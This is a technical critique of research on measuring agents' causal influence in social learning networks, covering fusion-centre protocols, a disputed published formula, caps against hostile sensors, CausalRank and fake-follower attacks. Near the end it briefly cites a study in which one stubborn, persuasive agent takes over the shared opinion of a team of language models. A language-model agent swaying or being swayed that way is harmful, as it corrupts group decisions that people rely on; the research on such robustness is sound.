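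Correlations between the other agents also affect how often the verdict is wrong, but A's score is 0.43 in every case. If the random errors in B's and C's evidence always move together, the standard deviation rises to 0.43 and the verdict is wrong about 26% of the time. If the errors always move in opposite directions, they nearly cancel out and the verdict is almost never wrong.

The contrast is greater in the simulated group of twelve. Agent 1's score is about 0.09 when its belief is fixed at even odds. The model gives a wrong verdict about once in two million rounds if the other eleven agents' observations are independent, and in about 5% of rounds if they are perfectly correlated.

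Kayaalp and Sayed present it as a strength that the score doesn't depend on correlation. In a simulated network of eleven agents, they varied the correlation between two agents' observations. The correlation between the two agents' long-run beliefs changed, but their influence on each other stayed the same. A causal measure should behave this way if the aim is to distinguish influence from shared data. But the other agents' shared errors also determine how well the group withstands a stuck member, and the score doesn't account for them.

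They can even change which agent is the most dangerous. The table below compares two cases. In the first, all readings are independent. In the second, A and C have perfectly correlated errors, perhaps because they use the same faulty instrument, while B's errors remain independent. In each row, one agent's belief is fixed at even odds.

| Fixed agent | Influence score | Wrong verdicts, all readings independent | Wrong verdicts, A and C correlated |
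|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 18% | 18% |
| B | 0.39 | 14% | 22% |
| C | 0.37 | 13% | 13% |

When the agents' readings are independent, the chance of error ranks the agents in the same order as the score. When A and C share their errors, fixing B harms the group's decision most, because the remaining two agents are misled at the same time.

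## Agents that report only some of the time

The calculations so far assume that every agent reports in every round. Connected cars rarely do, because they lose signal and because cars that meet by chance have no common schedule. A battery-powered sensor may also skip reports to save energy, or because its belief has hardly changed. Kayaalp and colleagues therefore give each agent a participation probability, pₖ, which is the chance that it reports in a given round. They assume that agents miss rounds at random, independently of earlier rounds and of each other. This assumption can fail in practice. For example, several cars may lose signal together in a tunnel, and a sensor that reports only when its readings change sends an unrepresentative sample of its evidence.

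### What happens to a silent agent

Kayaalp and colleagues compare two protocols. In both, the fusion centre replaces a missing report in the average with its own belief from the previous round, so a silent agent neither raises nor lowers the group's log-belief ratio. The protocols differ in what the silent agent receives.

Under the asymmetric protocol, an agent that sends nothing still receives the new group belief. This suits networks in which uploading takes more resources than downloading, for instance because the server can broadcast one message to everyone. Under the symmetric protocol, such an agent receives nothing and continues from its own latest belief. This may happen because the connection has failed in both directions or because the operator is withholding updates to encourage agents to contribute.

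The protocol determines what happens to the evidence an agent gathers while it is silent. Suppose a car misses nine rounds and reports in the tenth. Under the asymmetric protocol, the car replaces its belief with the group's after every round, so the nine unreported readings are lost and the report contains only one new reading. Under the symmetric protocol, the report contains all ten readings, but the car has added them to the group belief it received before the silence, which is now out of date.

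Both protocols still lead the group to the truth when nobody intervenes. In the EPFL doctoral thesis *Sequential Reasoning with Socially Caused Beliefs*, Kayaalp (2025) proves this under the same conditions as before, provided that the agents needed to rule out the false hypotheses report at least occasionally. The definition of the influence score therefore stays the same. Under the intervention, agent m still reports only with probability pₘ, and it sends its fixed belief whenever it reports.

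### The published formulas

For the asymmetric protocol, Kayaalp and colleagues give the long-run log-belief ratio as

λ∞(θ) = (1/πₘ) Σ(k≠m) πₖpₖdₖ(θ) + pₘr(θ)

and for the symmetric protocol as

λ∞(θ) = (1/(πₘpₘ)) Σ(k≠m) πₖdₖ(θ) / (1 − πₖ(1 − pₖ)) + r(θ)

As before, r is the log-belief ratio of the fixed belief, and the score follows from λ∞. If every participation probability is 1, both expressions reduce to the formula for agents that always report.

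The symmetric formula follows from a balance. In the long run, the reports must on average leave the group's ratio where it is. Let eₖ be the average amount by which agent k's log-belief ratio exceeds the group's when it reports. Then

Σ(k≠m) πₖpₖeₖ + πₘpₘ(r − λ∞) = 0

An agent that reports in a fraction pₖ of the rounds brings 1/pₖ rounds' worth of readings each time, so eₖ is roughly dₖ/pₖ. Multiplying eₖ by the participation probability pₖ gives roughly dₖ, so the group loses almost none of the agent's evidence when the agent is sometimes silent. The exact value is eₖ = dₖ / [pₖ(1 − πₖ(1 − pₖ))]. The extra factor 1 − πₖ(1 − pₖ) arises because an agent receives the group belief only in rounds when its own report has just raised it, and keeps that slightly higher belief while silent. Substituting eₖ into the balance gives the published result.

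From the two formulas, Kayaalp and colleagues derive a threshold. They conclude that agent m has more influence under the symmetric protocol than under the asymmetric one if its fixed belief favours the false hypothesis strongly enough:

log [ μₘ(θ) / μₘ(θ°) ] ≥ Σ(k≠m) [ πₖdₖ(θ) / (πₘ(1 − pₘ)) ] · [ 1/(pₘ(1 − πₖ(1 − pₖ))) − pₖ ]

The left-hand side is −r(θ), which they call the strength of the misinformation. They expect extreme misinformation from hostile agents but not from faulty ones, so they recommend the asymmetric protocol against attacks and the symmetric protocol against faults.

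### Why the asymmetric formula cannot be right

An agent that never reports should have no influence. Kayaalp and colleagues make this point about the symmetric protocol, where the limit grows to infinity as pₘ approaches zero, so the score falls to zero. With the asymmetric formula, however, the last term disappears as pₘ approaches zero but the first does not change, so the score stays above zero. If the fixed belief is uniform, r is zero and pₘ drops out of the formula. In the worked example with agents A, B and C, A's uniform-belief score would be 0.43 even if A never sent a report, as long as B and C always did.

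A second check compares the two protocols when the agent under test is the only one that misses rounds. The protocols differ only in whether a silent agent receives an update, and an agent with a fixed belief ignores updates, so both protocols must give the same result. But if A's belief is fixed at even odds and A reports in half of the rounds, the symmetric formula gives a limit of 0.14/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.56 and a score of 0.36, while the asymmetric formula gives a limit of 0.28 and a score of 0.43.

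The error comes from one step in the proof. Let qₖ equal 1 if agent k reports in a round and 0 if it does not. Another agent k contributes λ + qₖxₖ to the average, since the fusion centre uses its own ratio λ when the agent is silent. For the same reason, agent m contributes r when it reports and λ when it does not, or (1 − qₘ)λ + qₘr. Kayaalp states all this correctly. Weighting and adding the contributions gives

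λ′ = (1 − πₘ)λ + πₘ(1 − qₘ)λ + Σ(k≠m) πₖqₖxₖ + πₘqₘr

but the next line of the proof leaves out the second term, πₘ(1 − qₘ)λ. This term is the belief that the fusion centre fills in when agent m is silent. Suppose the group's log-belief ratio is 10 and A, with its weight of 0.5, misses a round. The fusion centre fills the gap with its own ratio of 10, and the new evidence from B and C raises the average to 10.14. Without the missing term, the ratio falls to 5.14, although A has sent nothing.

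Keeping the term makes the multiplier of λ equal to 1 − πₘqₘ, so the group loses evidence only when agent m actually reports. Whether it reports is independent of the group's earlier belief, so the average follows

λ̄′ = (1 − πₘpₘ)λ̄ + Σ(k≠m) πₖpₖdₖ + πₘpₘr

and setting λ̄′ equal to λ̄ gives the corrected limit:

λ∞(θ) = (1/(πₘpₘ)) Σ(k≠m) πₖpₖdₖ(θ) + r(θ)

This formula passes both checks. It is also the formula for agents that always report, with every confidence weight πₖ replaced by πₖpₖ. Kayaalp and colleagues describe their result this way in words, but their printed formula makes that replacement for the other agents and not for agent m's own weight in the denominator.

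The printed limit is exactly pₘ times the corrected one. It therefore has the right sign and correctly predicts which of two hypotheses the group will favour, but it is too close to zero. The error is small for an agent that reports in almost every round and large for one that seldom reports.

The printed formula would be correct if the fusion centre counted agent m as undecided whenever agent m did not report. But the fusion centre would then have to treat agent m differently from the other agents, whose missing reports it fills in with the group's belief, and it has no information about which agent an investigator is testing.

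The conference paper of July 2024 and the thesis of February 2025 give the same formula, though only the thesis includes the proof. Neither contains a correction. Kayaalp's *Publications* list, last updated in December 2024, includes the journal article of November 2024 but no correction to it. The objection applies to the formula as printed in the conference paper and the thesis, and the final journal text may differ.

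### Twelve agents with different participation

The simulation of twelve agents shows how much the missing term matters. Agents 1 to 3 report with probability 0.8, agents 4 to 6 with 0.6, agents 7 to 9 with 0.4 and agents 10 to 12 with 0.2. The confidence weights are 0.125 for agents 1 to 4, 0.075 for agents 5 to 8 and 0.05 for agents 9 to 12. Kayaalp and colleagues repeated the simulation for each protocol, again fixing agent 1's belief at even odds.

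The table gives the formulas' results for readings with a variance of one. The last column shows agent 2's share of the sum of the twelve uniform-belief scores. Agent 2 has the largest share under both protocols, and ties with agent 4 when everyone always reports.

| Protocol | Limit with agent 1 fixed | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's share of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent always reports | 2.375 | 0.085 | 24% |
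| Asymmetric, as printed | 1.285 | 0.217 | 18% |
| Asymmetric, corrected | 1.606 | 0.167 | 29% |
| Symmetric | 3.084 | 0.044 | 36% |

Agent 1 has almost four times as much influence under the asymmetric protocol as under the symmetric one, because the other eleven agents lose the readings they take while silent. The lost readings also slow the group down when nobody intervenes. The group's log-belief ratio then rises by 0.31 per round if every agent always reports, by about 0.23 under the symmetric protocol, and by 0.17 under the asymmetric one.

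Kayaalp and colleagues report that the simulated averages closely matched the theoretical curves under both protocols. The match is puzzling for the asymmetric protocol, because a simulation that followed it would have levelled off near 1.61, which is 0.32 above the printed limit, and the random error in an average of 1,000 runs is only about 0.015. The simulation probably treated agent 1 as undecided when it was silent, as the printed formula does. If so, the match confirms the algebra after the missing term but not the description of the protocol.

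The correction most affects agents that rarely report. Agent 10 takes part in a fifth of the rounds, and its uniform-belief score falls from 0.033 to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The correction also changes the agents' ranking. Agents 1 and 4 have the same weight, but agent 4 has better data, and the printed formula gives it a score of 0.25, above agent 1's 0.22. However, agent 4 reports less often, and its corrected score is 0.14, below agent 1's 0.17.

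Kayaalp and colleagues also argue that the asymmetric protocol is fairer because it spreads influence more evenly. The corrected scores support this only in part. Under them, influence is more even than in the symmetric protocol but less even than when every agent reports. With the printed formula, it comes out more even than when every agent reports. It is also debatable whether this kind of evenness is fair. Equal scores mean that every agent has the same power to hold the group back, but they are a poor measure of whether the group uses each agent's evidence.

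### Whether strong lies reverse the comparison

The corrected formula has no threshold, because the term r enters both limits in the same way and the difference between the protocols is therefore the same at every fixed belief. The symmetric limit is always at least as high as the asymmetric one, because each agent's evidence is multiplied by 1/(1 − πₖ(1 − pₖ)), which is at least 1, rather than by pₖ, which is at most 1. An agent therefore has at least as much influence under the asymmetric protocol, however large its lie. The scores are equal only if all the other informative agents always report or the fixed belief is certain.

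The next table shows agent 1's score as its fixed belief in the truth becomes more extreme.

| Fixed belief in the truth | Asymmetric, as printed | Asymmetric, corrected | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.292 |
| 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.819 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9977 | 0.9995 | 0.9978 |

The published asymmetric score falls below the symmetric one only in the last row of the table. The published threshold for agent 1 is a log ratio of about 9, which means the agent reports that the false hypothesis is about 8,000 times as probable as the truth. At that threshold, the group's belief in the truth is about 0.003 under either protocol.

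Even if the printed formula were right, the asymmetric protocol would not protect the verdict from an extreme liar, whatever the weights and participation probabilities. As agent m's lie grows, the printed asymmetric limit reaches zero no later than the symmetric limit does. The two limits cross only at or below zero, where the group no longer favours the truth. Agent 1 reverses the expected verdict by reporting a belief in the truth below 0.167 under the asymmetric protocol, but has to report one below 0.044 under the symmetric protocol.

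An attacker also has no reason to miss rounds. If agent 1 reports every time while the others keep their usual participation, pₘ is 1 and the term missing from the printed formula is zero, so the printed and corrected formulas agree. Agent 1's uniform-belief score is then 0.217 under the asymmetric protocol and 0.078 under the symmetric one. The published threshold has 1 − pₘ in the denominator, so it rises to infinity as pₘ approaches 1. By the published formulas, an attacker who never misses a round therefore does more harm under the asymmetric protocol, no matter how extreme the lie is.

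### Seven cameras counting a crowd

Kayaalp and colleagues took the recordings for their seven-camera crowd count from WILDTRACK, a dataset of synchronised video shot outside the main building of ETH Zurich. The cameras are fixed, and all of them cover the area where they count people. Each camera uses a pretrained neural network to count people. The researchers converted the network's estimates into likelihoods using some samples from the same dataset. They gave every camera a weight of one seventh and, for the two protocols with missed reports, a participation probability of 0.5.

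They compared the group's most probable count with the true count over time, then calculated each camera's share of the total uniform-belief score. In the chart in Kayaalp's thesis, the scale for these shares runs only from 0.11 to 0.15. Seven equally influential cameras would each have a share of 0.143, so no camera stands out by much. The scores were most uneven under the symmetric protocol, which Kayaalp considers consistent with the simulation.

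That agreement follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on what the cameras recorded. When the weights are equal and every camera reports, a camera's limit is the sum of the other six cameras' informativeness. A participation probability of 0.5 multiplies this sum by about 2.15 under the symmetric protocol and by 0.5 in the printed asymmetric formula. A larger multiplier widens the differences between the cameras. In the corrected formula the multiplier is 1, because halving everyone's participation slows the loss of old evidence and the arrival of new evidence equally. The asymmetric scores should therefore be the same as those for cameras that always report.

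Comparing the group's estimate with the true number of people tests how accurate the group is, but not whether the influence scores are right, because the true influence of each camera is unknown. The researchers could easily test the scores directly with recorded video. They could replay it with one camera's belief fixed at uniform, measure how far the group's belief in the true count falls, and compare this drop with the formula's result. They don't report doing so.

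Such a test would be worthwhile because the recordings don't fit the theory well. The formulas assume that the truth stays the same and that each round brings independent evidence. In the recordings, the true count changes as people walk in and out. The cameras also record sixty frames a second, so a person hidden behind someone else in one frame is almost certainly still hidden in the next, and the network repeats its error instead of averaging it out. The score also treats all wrong answers alike. If a camera with a fixed belief moves the group's count from the correct 20 to 21, the loss of belief in the true count can be as large as if it had moved the count to 50.

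### Limiting faulty and hostile sensors

Kayaalp and colleagues suggest that the formulas could help engineers anticipate attacks and malfunctions. One safeguard is to limit how much a single report can sway the group. Engineers have to set this limit carefully, because an outlying report may come from a broken or compromised sensor, but it may also come from the only car that has reached the ice.

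Under the asymmetric protocol, the fusion centre can see how much new evidence each report contains. Every agent starts from the group belief that the fusion centre has just sent out, so subtracting the group's log-belief ratio from the agent's leaves only the evidence from the latest reading. Suppose the fusion centre caps this evidence at some value t in either direction. The most that a hostile agent m can then take away from the group is πₘpₘt per round on average, while the others supply Σ πₖpₖdₖ. The group still becomes certain of the truth if

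t < (1/(πₘpₘ)) Σ(k≠m) πₖpₖdₖ(θ)

for every false hypothesis. The right-hand side is the corrected limit for a uniform fixed belief, so the quantity that determines an agent's influence also determines how tight its cap has to be. The same cap deals with a stuck sensor. When the group's log-belief ratio is 12.5, a sensor that reports even odds appears to have found evidence of −12.5, and the fusion centre reduces this to −t.

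Caps mainly weaken the honest readings of good sensors. Because an attacker can report every round, a cautious engineer would set pₘ to 1 in the formula. In the group of twelve, the cap for agent 1 then has to be below about 1.29, and only about 1% of its honest readings are stronger than that. Agent 2 has the same weight but better data, and its cap has to be below 0.99, which would weaken 38% of its honest readings. A designer also has to estimate in advance how informative each agent is and allow for any hypothesis being true, since neither is known at the fusion centre.

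Caps are harder to apply under the symmetric protocol. An agent returning from a long silence sends a report that combines many new readings with an old group belief. The fusion centre would have to store what it last sent to that agent, and when, to work out how much of the report is new. It would also have to raise the cap with the length of the silence, which a hostile agent could exploit by staying silent.

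The influence scores are therefore not enough to choose between the protocols. With plain averaging, the symmetric protocol gives a faulty or hostile agent less influence, contrary to the published advice about attackers. But under this protocol, silent agents do not receive the group's decision. A car that can receive but not send would get no warning of ice from the cars ahead. The influence score does not count this because it measures only the belief held by the fusion centre.

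Kayaalp and colleagues propose studying fusion based on medians, which could also help because a single extreme report can't shift a median arbitrarily far. *Robust Federated Inference* examines a related problem, in which a server queries several models and combines their predictions. It finds that existing methods are vulnerable to even simple attacks, but that the error from averaging is small when the honest models give similar answers. Cars with different sensors may not give similar answers. On the icy road, the camera and the thermometer were useful together because they ruled out different hypotheses.

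## Influence between agents in a network

Many groups have no fusion centre. Cars on a remote road may be able to exchange beliefs only with cars in radio range, and people on social media mostly see posts from accounts they follow. Each agent then forms its own belief from the beliefs that reach it, so there is no single group belief to measure. Kayaalp and Sayed therefore give each pair of agents its own score, C(m→k), for the influence of agent m on agent k. An agent's influence can vary greatly between members. For example, a car may sway the car directly behind it but barely affect one several kilometres back.

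### Averaging without a server

Let w(ℓ→k) be the weight that agent k gives to the belief of agent ℓ. It is zero if k does not hear from ℓ. Each agent chooses its own weights, which sum to one and may include a weight on its own belief. In every round, all agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as before, and then take a weighted geometric average of the beliefs they hear. In log-belief ratios, the round becomes

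λₖ′(θ) = Σ(ℓ) w(ℓ→k) · [ λₗ(θ) + xₗ(θ) ]

A chain of links must run from every agent to every other, and at least one agent must give some weight to its own belief. Under these conditions, if the network as a whole can identify the truth, every agent becomes certain of it, including those with no useful observations of their own. The score's baseline is therefore still 1.

All agents also learn at the same long-run speed, Σ vₗdₗ, where vₗ is the eigenvector centrality of agent ℓ, a common measure of importance in a network. An agent is central if central agents give it a lot of weight. Centrality depends only on the weights, not on how well informed the agents are.

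### Cutting the incoming links

As in a group with a server, fixing agent m's belief cuts every link into m but none of the links out of it. For every other agent k, the average log-belief ratio follows

λ̄ₖ′ = Σ(ℓ≠m) w(ℓ→k) · (λ̄ₗ + dₗ) + w(m→k) · r

where r is again the log-belief ratio of the fixed belief. The equation becomes simpler if uₖ = λ̄ₖ − r stands for how far agent k is above the fixed belief. Since k's weights sum to one, r cancels:

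uₖ′ = Σ(ℓ≠m) w(ℓ→k) · (uₗ + dₗ)

The weights among the remaining agents form a matrix R, which is the full table of weights without agent m's row and column. Writing the equation for all these agents at once gives u′ = Rᵀ(u + d), where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. In the long run u stops changing, so (I − Rᵀ)u = Rᵀd, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for u and adding r back gives

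λ∞ = [ (I − Rᵀ)⁻¹ − I ] d + r

with r added to every agent's entry. Each entry of λ∞ then yields a score in the same way as the limit for a group with a server.

The matrix in square brackets is easier to understand as a sum:

(I − Rᵀ)⁻¹ − I = Rᵀ + (Rᵀ)² + (Rᵀ)³ + …

The first term contains the direct weights between agents. The second multiplies the weights along each two-step path from ℓ to k and adds up the results. The third does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Agent ℓ's evidence therefore counts towards k's belief in proportion to the total weight of all paths from ℓ to k. This total excludes paths through m, because m now ignores everything it hears. Agent m has a strong influence on k if k would otherwise get most of its evidence from or through m.

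The term r is the same for all agents, however far they are from m. Influence varies between them only because some get more evidence from elsewhere.

In a fully connected network where every agent uses the same weights π₁, …, πₙ, the one-step paths from ℓ to k have total weight πₗ, the two-step paths πₗ(1 − πₘ) and the three-step paths πₗ(1 − πₘ)². The sum over all lengths is πₗ/πₘ, which gives the server formula, (1/πₘ) Σ(ℓ≠m) πₗdₗ + r.

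### A one-way ring

A ring shows how influence changes with distance. Suppose each agent gives a weight α to its own belief and 1 − α to that of the agent before it. If agent 1's belief is fixed, agent k's limit is

λₖ = (d₂ + … + dₖ₋₁)/(1 − α) + αdₖ/(1 − α) + r

With α = 0.5, each agent between 1 and k contributes twice its informativeness, because the weights of the paths its evidence can take add up to 2. For example, agent 2's evidence can reach agent 3 in one step, with a weight of 0.5, or in two steps by staying a round at either agent, which gives two paths with a weight of 0.25 each. Three paths take three steps, with a weight of 0.125 each. Over all path lengths, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 + … = 2.

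The table shows agent 1's uniform-belief scores in a ring of six weak road sensors with d = 0.125 and α = 0.5. In the last column, agent 3 has a better sensor, with d = 0.5.

| Affected agent | Steps from agent 1 | Score, equal sensors | Score, better sensor at agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

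Agent 1's influence fades along the ring because each agent adds its own evidence. The better sensor reduces agent 1's influence on agent 3 and every agent after it, but not on agent 2, which hears only from agent 1 and itself. Kayaalp and Sayed conclude that an agent's sphere of influence is larger when no informative agents are nearby. Agents are also influenced less when they are more self-confident. With equal sensors, raising α to 0.9 lowers agent 1's score on agent 2 from 0.47 to 0.25.

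The fixed belief takes time to travel round the ring. Kayaalp and Sayed's formula for the agents' average position after n rounds stops the path sum at length n but adds r in full to every agent. This is correct if all agents start from the fixed belief, for example if everyone starts at even odds and the investigator fixes even odds. Otherwise, only part of r has arrived after n rounds. In the ring of six, none of it can reach agent 6 before the fifth round. About 3% has arrived after five rounds and 62% after ten.

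### Fixing several agents at once

To measure the joint influence of several agents, an investigator deletes their rows and columns from the table of weights. The formula otherwise stays the same if they share one fixed belief. If their beliefs differ, r becomes a weighted average of those beliefs that varies from agent to agent. Each belief's weight in the average is the total weight of the paths from the agent holding it that do not pass through another fixed agent.

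In the ring with equal sensors, suppose agent 1 always reports even odds and agent 4 always reports a belief of 0.1 in the truth. Agents 2 and 3 depend entirely on agent 1 and end with beliefs of 0.53 and 0.59. Agents 5 and 6 hear from agent 1 only through agent 4, which no longer passes anything on, so they end at 0.11 and 0.14. The split between the two pairs is permanent, although all four agents have equally good data.

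Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, studied disagreement in networks where some parts send information to others but never receive any back. They used arithmetic instead of geometric averaging. Under certain conditions, the senders determined the receiving agents' final beliefs, regardless of the receivers' own observations, and different receivers reached different conclusions. Fixing some agents' beliefs turns an ordinary network into one of this kind, with those agents as the senders.

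### How forgetting limits control

In adaptive social learning, where agents deliberately forget old evidence, let δ be the fraction of the log-belief ratio that they discard in every round. They may also multiply new evidence by a factor β. Kayaalp and Sayed show that the limit under the intervention becomes

λ∞ = (I − (1 − δ)Rᵀ)⁻¹ (r·wₘ + βRᵀd)

where wₘ lists the weights that the other agents give to agent m. Old information now loses a fraction δ of its strength each time an agent passes it on. The fixed agent repeats its belief at full strength in every round, but its distant listeners hear only a weakened version.

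The next table again uses the ring of equal sensors, with δ = 0.1 and β = 1. The third column gives the factor that multiplies r in each agent's limit. Without forgetting, this factor would always be 1. The last two columns show what happens when agent 1's belief is fixed at even odds.

| Affected agent | Steps from agent 1 | Share of r that arrives | Belief in the truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
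| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

These scores are lower partly because adaptive agents never become certain. Without an intervention, each agent in this ring settles at a belief of about 0.78, and the score measures the drop from there. Influence also fades faster with distance. Agent 1's influence on agent 6 is 40% of its influence on agent 2, compared with 52% without forgetting. Agent 6 is also harder to mislead. Agent 1 has to report a belief in the truth below 0.14 to reverse agent 6's expected verdict, whereas 0.25 was low enough without forgetting.

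Forgetting offers no such protection in a group with a server. The limit there is

λ∞ = [ β Σ(k≠m) πₖdₖ + πₘr ] / [ 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − πₘ) ]

For an agent with a weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.1, raising r by one raises this limit by only 0.09. But forgetting shrinks the honest agents' evidence by the same factor, so with β = 1 the expected verdict reverses at the same fixed belief as before. The ring gives a different result because the fixed belief has travelled further than most of the evidence that opposes it.

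The lower baseline has two other effects. First, a score can be negative. If agent 1 in the ring always reports a belief of 0.99 in the truth, agent 2's belief rises from 0.78 to 0.99, so the score is −0.21. Second, an agent's own informativeness now affects its score, because its evidence helps determine how confident the others are without an intervention. In the three-agent example with a server, agent A's uniform-belief score is 0.31 when δ = 0.1. A sensor ten times better would raise the score to 0.44. Without forgetting, the better sensor would not change the score.

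### Turning pairwise scores into a ranking

A network of K agents has K(K − 1) pairwise scores. The simplest way to rank the agents is to average each agent's scores over all the others, which Kayaalp and Sayed call average influence ranking. An agent's average score is the average drop in the other agents' belief in the truth.

Their preferred method, CausalRank, gives more weight to influence over agents who are themselves influential. It works as follows:

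1. For each agent m, delete its row and column from the table of weights and calculate the other agents' limits under a uniform fixed belief.
2. Convert the limits into uniform-belief scores C(m→k), and enter them in a table with one row for each m and one column for each k.
3. Fill the diagonal with 1 − 1/H, where H is the number of hypotheses. This is the drop in an agent's own belief when it is fixed at uniform.
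4. Find the positive ranking scores q that satisfy ρqₘ = Σ(k) C(m→k)qₖ for every agent m, where ρ is the table's largest eigenvalue.

The last step can be done iteratively, starting with the same ranking score for every agent. Each agent's new score is the sum of its influences on other agents, weighted by those agents' current scores. This calculation is repeated until the ratios between scores stop changing. The first pass produces the same order as the simple average, and later passes give more weight to influence on high-ranking agents.

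Google's original PageRank algorithm ranked websites in a similar way, by giving more credit for links from important sites. A link between websites is a direct connection, so PageRank has to repeat its calculation to account for indirect ones. C(m→k) already includes the influence that reaches k through other agents. CausalRank therefore partly counts indirect influence twice, and its scores no longer correspond to a drop in anyone's belief. The simple average is a better measure of how much harm a faulty agent would do on average.

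The calculation time depends mainly on the matrix inversions. In a network of K agents, inverting one matrix takes a number of operations proportional to K³, so a separate inversion for each agent would take a total proportional to K⁴. But the matrices differ only in which agent is missing, so Kayaalp and Sayed invert one of them and then adjust the result for each agent. Each adjustment takes on the order of K² operations, which keeps the total proportional to K³. Doubling the number of agents therefore multiplies the work by about eight instead of sixteen. With 80 agents, the faster method took roughly a tenth of the time.

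Both rankings can differ sharply from eigenvector centrality. In the one-way ring, all agents have the same centrality even when agent 3 has a better sensor than the others. But agent 3's average influence is then 0.35, the highest in the ring, while agent 2's is 0.22, the lowest, because everything agent 2 sends must first pass through agent 3, the best-informed member. CausalRank puts the six agents in the same order as the simple average.

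### Eleven simulated agents

Kayaalp and Sayed tested the rankings on a simulated network of eleven agents choosing between two hypotheses. Every agent gave equal weight to itself and to each neighbour it heard from. Agents 1 and 11 had the best data, with an informativeness of 0.32, while agents 5 and 6 had no informative data and relied entirely on the others.

The pairwise scores depended on more than direct links. Agent 11 strongly influenced agents 2 and 8, although neither heard from it directly. Agent 1 strongly influenced the uninformed agent 5 and, through it, agent 6. Agent 1 influenced agent 6 even more than agent 5 did, because fixing an agent's belief also removes its evidence from the network. Fixing agent 1 removes some of the best evidence, while fixing agent 5 only blocks what others send through it.

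Agent 11 came first in both causal rankings, the simple average and CausalRank, but eigenvector centrality placed it lower. Centrality also gave relatively high scores to agents 2 and 5, which ranked low in both causal rankings. The two causal rankings mostly agreed. The main exception was agent 9, which ranked higher under CausalRank because it substantially influenced agent 11.

The researchers also varied the forgetting fraction and measured the average influence that agents one, two and three links away had on agent 4. When agents forgot faster, the more distant ones had less influence on agent 4, as in the ring.

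### Buying followers

Advertisers and sponsors pay for popularity, so people have a reason to buy fake followers. Kayaalp and Sayed simulated this by picking one of the eleven agents at random and adding bots that followed it. The bots had no information of their own and no meaningful influence on the other agents. The researchers repeated the experiment 5,000 times and recorded the chosen agent's average rank. A randomly chosen agent has an expected rank of 6, so the average should stay at 6 if the bots don't affect the ranking.

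Ranking by number of followers was easy to manipulate, and the average influence ranking also changed noticeably. CausalRank stayed close to 6. Results were similar in random networks of 20, 40, 60 and 80 agents, with 50 networks of each size.

A bot that follows only the chosen agent and has no evidence of its own adopts that agent's fixed belief completely. With two hypotheses, each bot therefore adds the maximum uniform-belief score of 0.5 to the chosen agent's sum in the simple average. Other agents gain less from the bot because their influence on it has to pass through the chosen agent, which adds its own evidence. In CausalRank, however, a bot that nobody follows has a ranking score of zero, so influence over it adds nothing to an agent's score. If no real agent follows the bots, buying more of them cannot change the order of the real agents.

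The experiment therefore tests one particular attack, which CausalRank defeats by design. A more careful attacker would get real users to follow the bots, perhaps by having the bots follow them first in the hope that they follow back. If the weights come from lists of who follows whom, the algorithm will count these users as influenced by the bots, even if they never read the bots' posts. The bots would then appear to carry the chosen agent's influence to real people, and CausalRank would rank that agent higher.

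### Research on stubborn agents

Researchers in opinion dynamics have long studied agents whose opinions never change, which they call stubborn agents. According to Kayaalp and Sayed, that research examines how fixed opinions affect a network, such as whether the other agents still reach agreement and how quickly, whereas their own hypothetical interventions measure how influential each agent is.

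Much of the research studies how an agent with a fixed belief influences a group. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) derives how strong a single bot must be to shift a network, and finds that this threshold does not depend on the pattern of links. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues find that one stubborn and persuasive agent can take over the shared opinion of a team of language models.

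But some researchers had already used fixed opinions to rank people. *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues, 2013) models people who repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, which lie between 0 and 1. Some people's opinions are fixed at 0. The harmonic influence of any other person is the long-run average opinion when that person's opinion is fixed at 1. The calculation uses the same kind of inverse matrix, and therefore the same sum over paths, as the formula for λ∞.

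Vassio and colleagues compare the network to an electrical circuit, in which opinions are voltages and stubborn agents are points with fixed voltages. On a line of agents with a stubborn agent at each end, one with opinion 0 and the other with opinion 1, the opinions in between rise in equal steps. The comparison requires each link to be equally strong in both directions, so it would not apply to a one-way ring.

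Harmonic influence and the influence score differ in what stops the fixed agent from persuading everyone. If people only average each other's opinions, any single stubborn agent eventually persuades everyone, so all members are equally influential. Harmonic influence therefore needs opponents who are also stubborn, and a member's harmonic influence depends on where those opponents are. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, acknowledge that the need for stubborn opponents limits where the measure applies. In the EPFL model, the opposition comes from the other agents' continuing observations, and a member's influence score depends on where the well-informed agents are.

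Kayaalp and Sayed cite Hunter and Zaman's work only as a study of how outcomes depend on where stubborn agents are located. The work is mainly about that question, and looks for the users a stubborn agent should target to shift the average opinion as far as possible. Choosing targets one at a time, taking the most useful one at each step, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Hunter and Zaman tested this method on Twitter networks discussing Brexit and the French Gilets Jaunes protests. They also give a formula for each member's harmonic influence and use it to rank members and shortlist targets.

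Later researchers extended the idea. *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation* (2016) replaces the stubborn opponents with a constant outside opinion that influences the other agents. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) measures the joint influence of a set of accounts, such as bots, and uses the other stubborn users' actual opinions instead of setting them to zero. *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (2025) also proposes measuring a stubborn agent's centrality by its long-run effect on the others.

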